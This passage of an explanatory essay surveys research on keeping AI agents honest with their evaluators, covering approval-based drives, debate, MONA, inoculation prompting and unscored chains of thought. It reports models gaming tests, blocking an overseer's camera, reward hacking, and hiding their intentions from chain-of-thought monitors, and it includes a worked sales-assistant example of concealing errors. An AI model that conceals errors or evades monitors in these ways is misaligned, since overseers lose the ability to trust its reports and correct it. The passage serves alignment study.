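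Byrnes explains the difference with a spider. If a person's brain penalises only the sight of a big spider, she can learn to feel better by closing her eyes. That won't help if her brain also penalises the thought of a spider nearby. Similarly, Alex can't escape his imagined Hugh by making sure the real one is elsewhere. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent had a crude version of this, since it kept rewarding itself after its caregiver left, but its rewards depended on its actions and not on its reasons for them.

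In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two ways for someone to become a proud wine connoisseur. On the *person-first* route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire wine connoisseurs, so he learns about wine and feels proud when he imagines their reaction. On the *desire-first* route, Bob starts out loving wine, comes to admire others who love it too, and then takes pride in being someone they would admire.

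On the person-first route, designers could choose whose approval an AI wants, but not which actions win it. Byrnes expects the AI would learn to seem honest. He therefore prefers the desire-first route, which starts with an AI that hates being confused and enjoys understanding things. It might come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and so take pride in doing the same. He thinks this is how he became so scrupulous about honesty himself. Either route would change what the AI learns from approval, without making its evaluators harder to mislead.

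The plan built on this idea is his favourite, but he says he hates it and expects it to fail. He compares the desire-first route to a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated device, and is unsure how part of it works even in people. To build Approval Reward, programmers would have to find the AI's internal concepts of human emotions, make sure it used them when thinking about people, and connect them to its rewards. No complete model of human emotions exists to guide them.

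Byrnes also has no solution to the dilemma of when to stop training the reactions that the AI uses to judge what is good or honest. If training continues indefinitely, the AI will eventually learn to exploit mistakes in the labels. If training stops, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing, and its old reactions may no longer indicate what is good or honest. A commenter on his essay about Alex and Hugh raised the related problem that nothing corrects an imagined judge who approves of the wrong things.

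The neuroscience is speculative too. Byrnes attributes these drives to a small number of hypothetical cell groups in the hypothalamus. His evidence for Approval Reward comes largely from everyday behaviour, which other theories might explain just as well. Language models behave somewhat as if they had a similar drive, perhaps because they imitate people, and researchers disagree about whether this would last as models become more capable. People sometimes refuse to deceive someone whose approval they want, which shows that a mind can work this way but not how to train one. That observation is more secure than Byrnes's theory of how the brain produces the behaviour.

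### Giving evaluators more help

Developers have also tested smaller changes, most of which don't alter the agent's design. The most direct is to help evaluators detect when they are being misled. In the earlier calculation, admitting an error earned 0.6 on average, while concealing one earned 0.9 if evaluators detected only 5% of such errors. If this help raised detection to 50%, concealment would earn 0 on average, so good enough help removes the incentive to mislead evaluators.

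In 2024, Khan and colleagues tried helping judges by having two language models argue for different answers to a question about a story the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Language model judges improved from 48% to 76%.

The same year, OpenAI trained a language model to criticise computer code. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers, and people preferred its criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring errors. But the model also invented bugs, though people working with it invented fewer than it did alone.

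False alarms can also lead evaluators to punish honesty. If invented criticisms made evaluators approve of only 40% of honest admissions, an admission would earn −0.2 on average. Concealing an error would still earn 0 at a detection rate of 50%, so it would again be the better choice. Both studies measured how well the judges did, not whether agents trained on their verdicts became more honest. Help also does nothing about errors that the evaluator and the helper both miss.

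### Approving each step instead of the outcome

An agent can also fool its evaluators by preparing the deception in advance. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this by crediting earlier actions for later rewards. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a method called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), which removes that credit. An overseer judges each step when the agent takes it, including how useful it is likely to be later. Training then strengthens or weakens the step based only on that approval and any immediate reward.

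Suppose the sales assistant first prepares a spreadsheet and then writes to the manager. If it leaves the source data visible, she will detect a concealed error 90% of the time, so it does best by admitting the error, which earns 0.6. If it hides the data, she will detect only 5% of concealed errors, and concealment earns 0.9. Ordinary training credits hiding the data with the extra 0.3. Under MONA, an overseer might give 0.2 for leaving the data visible and −0.2 for hiding it. The manager's later response doesn't affect the reward for this step, so the assistant learns to leave the data visible. Admitting the error then earns more than concealing it.

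In one of the DeepMind experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the overseer judged the tests themselves, and the model did not learn to do this. In a simpler experiment, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. Under ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with a box and push in another for extra reward. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended.

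MONA removes the reward for setting up a deception over several steps, but only if the overseer disapproves of the preparation. An overseer who thought the assistant was just tidying the spreadsheet might approve of hiding the data. If the error is hard to find anyway, concealing it takes only one step and still earns 0.9, so MONA doesn't prevent it. MONA also has much the same drawback as Christiano's proposal, because an agent can't learn a good long-term strategy whose early steps make no sense to the overseer.

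### Telling the model that an exploit is allowed

If developers can't remove every reward for cheating, they can try to change what the model learns from those that remain. In *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model during training that a particular exploit is acceptable. A model that then uses the exploit is acting within its instructions, so the reward does less to train a general tendency to break rules.

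MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models whose cheating in programming environments had led to wider misconduct. Changing one line of the prompt to present reward hacking as acceptable reduced the wider misconduct by 75–90%, although the models still cheated more than 99% of the time in training. The change therefore affected what the models generalised from the reward, but training still rewarded cheating.

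How developers give permission for reward hacking may matter. Khursheed and colleagues cite work by Jose and Stastny (2026), in which training on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misconduct once a model learned to hack. A document read earlier in training may affect the model less than an instruction that is present whenever it cheats.

This method has a risk for moral training. If developers tell the sales assistant that its only job in this exercise is to get the report past the reviewer, it might learn that concealment is fine when someone asks for it, including a dishonest user. Developers would therefore need to test the model both with and without similar permission.

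### Teaching the reasons behind rules

Explaining a rule is another way to change what a model learns from examples and rewards. If the sales assistant's training included the explanation that people make bad decisions when they rely on false figures, the assistant would have more reason to correct the total and not just apologise.

Some evidence suggests that this helps. Khursheed and colleagues cite Kutasov and colleagues (2026), who found that teaching a model the values behind good behaviour can help that behaviour carry over to new situations. They also cite Li and colleagues (2026), whose models were less likely to argue their way around rules that came with explanations.

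Khursheed and colleagues found little benefit from reasons, but their test was harder because they later rewarded their models for breaking the rules. Reasons may help a model interpret a rule without stopping it from learning to ignore the rule when rewarded for doing so. They also don't remove the reward for misleading an evaluator.

### Leaving the chain of thought unscored

Many developers try not to reward or punish what a model writes in its chain of thought. This can make dishonesty easier to see, though it does not make the model more honest. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that monitors caught far more reward hacking by programming agents when they read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. But when the researchers trained a model against such a monitor, the model learned to hide its intentions.

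For example, suppose the sales assistant writes "she won't check this total, so I'll leave it" and developers punish it whenever a monitor finds such a plan. It could avoid the punishment by admitting the error, for a reward of 0.6, or by concealing the error without writing down the plan, for a reward of 0.9. The second option also makes the assistant look reformed.

This has proved difficult to avoid in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several lapses that Anthropic disclosed. A technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed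 Claude Opus 4's chain of thought, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

Redwood Research thinks checking 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of inputs contained a chain of thought, the chance of finding at least one would be over 99.9%. The chance would be only about 1% for an error that affected one input in 10,000. A more thorough check would be to change only the chain of thought and see whether the reward changes.

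It is unclear how much these lapses affected the models. One Redwood researcher guesses that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but that the lapses are not the main cause. He suspects that Anthropic's models don't distinguish clearly between their reasoning and answers, and sometimes reason in the answer itself. Rewards for the answer can then shape the reasoning too, even if no grader sees the chain of thought. Redwood also notes that Anthropic's risk report for Mythos Preview relies little on the chain of thought, so these lapses weaken its conclusions less than they otherwise might.

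An unscored chain of thought can still mislead a monitor. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks without scoring the chain of thought. Monitors then caught a smaller share of the cheating by character-trained models than by the original gpt-oss-20b. They also cite Colognese and Ward (2026), who trained models to oppose cheating and then rewarded them for cheating. The models that learned to cheat did more motivated reasoning, and more of their cheating went unmentioned in the chain of thought.
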